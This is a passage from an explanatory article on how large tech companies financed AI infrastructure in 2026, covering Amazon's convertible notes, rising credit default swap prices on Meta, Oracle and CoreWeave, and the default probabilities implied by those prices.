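| Microsoft, US dollars, 29 October | 25 | 115 | 4.6 | not stated |
| Alphabet, euros, 2 November | 6 | over 17.1 | 2.9 | not stated |

Amazon raised money another way in December, by selling $13 billion of convertible notes. The notes pay just 0.75% a year, and holders can exchange them for shares at about $341 each, 30% above the share price on the day of the sale. Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale* adds that Amazon planned to spend $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit the dilution of its shareholders.

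The convertible's low interest rate is weak evidence of demand for Amazon's debt, since buyers were also paying for a chance to profit from its shares. In July the lowest rate on Amazon's ordinary bonds was 4.6%. Compared with borrowing at that rate, the convertible saves Amazon about $500 million a year, or $1.6 billion by January 2030, but the contracts use up most of the saving. Amazon had also arranged an $80 billion credit line a few weeks earlier, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). It could now raise a great deal of money without selling more ordinary bonds.

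### The rising price of insurance

While Alphabet and Microsoft were filling their order books, investors were paying more for credit default swaps, which insure against defaults. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the premium in basis points of the debt insured, usually for a five-year contract. In an example from S&P Global (2026), covering $10 million of one heavily indebted company's debt in late February cost about $164,000 a year, or 164 basis points.

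In mid-July, MUFG (2026) still described credit default swaps on hyperscalers, which insure against default, as only modestly more expensive than the investment-grade index. Insuring Meta's debt cost 73 basis points in May, according to the newsletter Briefs, and a record of nearly 115 on 22 October, according to *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026). The price for Oracle rose from 200 basis points in late July, according to Real Investment Advice, to about 275 in late October. For CoreWeave, a much weaker company that rents out data-centre capacity, the price was 1,145.

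These prices imply a probability of default:

yearly default risk ≈ price of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

five-year default risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^5

If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, Meta's price implies a default risk of about 1.9% a year, or 9% over five years. The five-year risk is about 21% for Oracle and 65% for CoreWeave. The CoreWeave figure agrees with *The Economist*'s estimate of more than 60%, which Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes.

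The true risks are probably lower, especially for Meta. Sellers of insurance charge extra for bearing risk, and heavy demand can push the price well above the expected loss. In May, insurance on Meta's debt already cost more than the 52 basis points on the index, although the average company in the index had a rating four notches lower. Andrew Weinberg of the hedge fund Saba Capital called the market "inefficient" and saw a rare opportunity to sell insurance, but anyone who sold it on Meta's debt in May was facing a loss by October.

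### Are banks just hedging their new bonds?

The price of insuring the bonds could have risen even if nobody thought the borrower was less creditworthy. A bank that sells a new issue may hold some of the bonds until it finds buyers, and may insure them in the meantime. Heavy issuance could therefore increase demand for insurance and raise its price.

Slok rejects this explanation in Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story*, and two pieces of evidence support him. Even Amazon's July sale ended with $16 billion more orders than bonds, so its underwriters should have had few left over. And in August, BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* found that dealers were net short of corporate bonds, meaning they had sold more than they owned. Dealers with many unsold bonds would normally be net long. But BNY's figure covers all corporate bonds, so dealers could still have held some hyperscaler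 debt.

Slok's argument concerns new bonds, but banks also have reason to insure their loans to hyperscalers and to the data-centre companies that depend on them. S&P analysts cited by MUFG said that banks and other institutions were increasingly using swaps to hedge both kinds of exposure, partly because swaps had become easier to trade than bonds. A bank that has promised Amazon part of an $80 billion credit line may need to insure some of its share to stay within its risk limits, even if it considers Amazon financially sound. Some of the rise may therefore reflect banks hedging their loans rather than doubts about AI, even if unsold bonds are ruled out as a cause.

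### Full order books and expensive insurance

Higher yields help explain how orders can be strong while insurance is expensive. If every investor decides that a company's debt should pay 20 basis points more, the price of insuring it rises by about that much, the company's older bonds fall in price, and the banks open the next sale at a yield 20 basis points higher. Investors then order as much as before, so the coverage ratio doesn't change even though they now require a higher yield.

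An investor who buys a bond and insures it against default can also add to the order book and push up the price of insurance at the same time. In November, Oracle's banks initially marketed its 20-year notes at about 360 basis points over Treasuries, when five years of default insurance cost about 275 basis points a year. A fund that bought the notes at that spread and insured them would have kept about 85 basis points a year over Treasuries for five years, with little exposure to a default in that time.

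The two signals also come largely from different companies. Alphabet and Microsoft had the fullest order books, while Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave had the sharpest reported increases in insurance costs. Meta sold no ordinary dollar bonds between April and the end of October, so there is no order book from that period to compare with its record insurance price.

Bond spreads widened as the price of default insurance rose, even for the strongest borrowers. By early November, spreads on some of Alphabet's existing euro bonds had widened by as much as 60 basis points since they began trading. The spread on Microsoft's 2057 bond widened by about 15 basis points during October, when the company drew $115 billion of orders.
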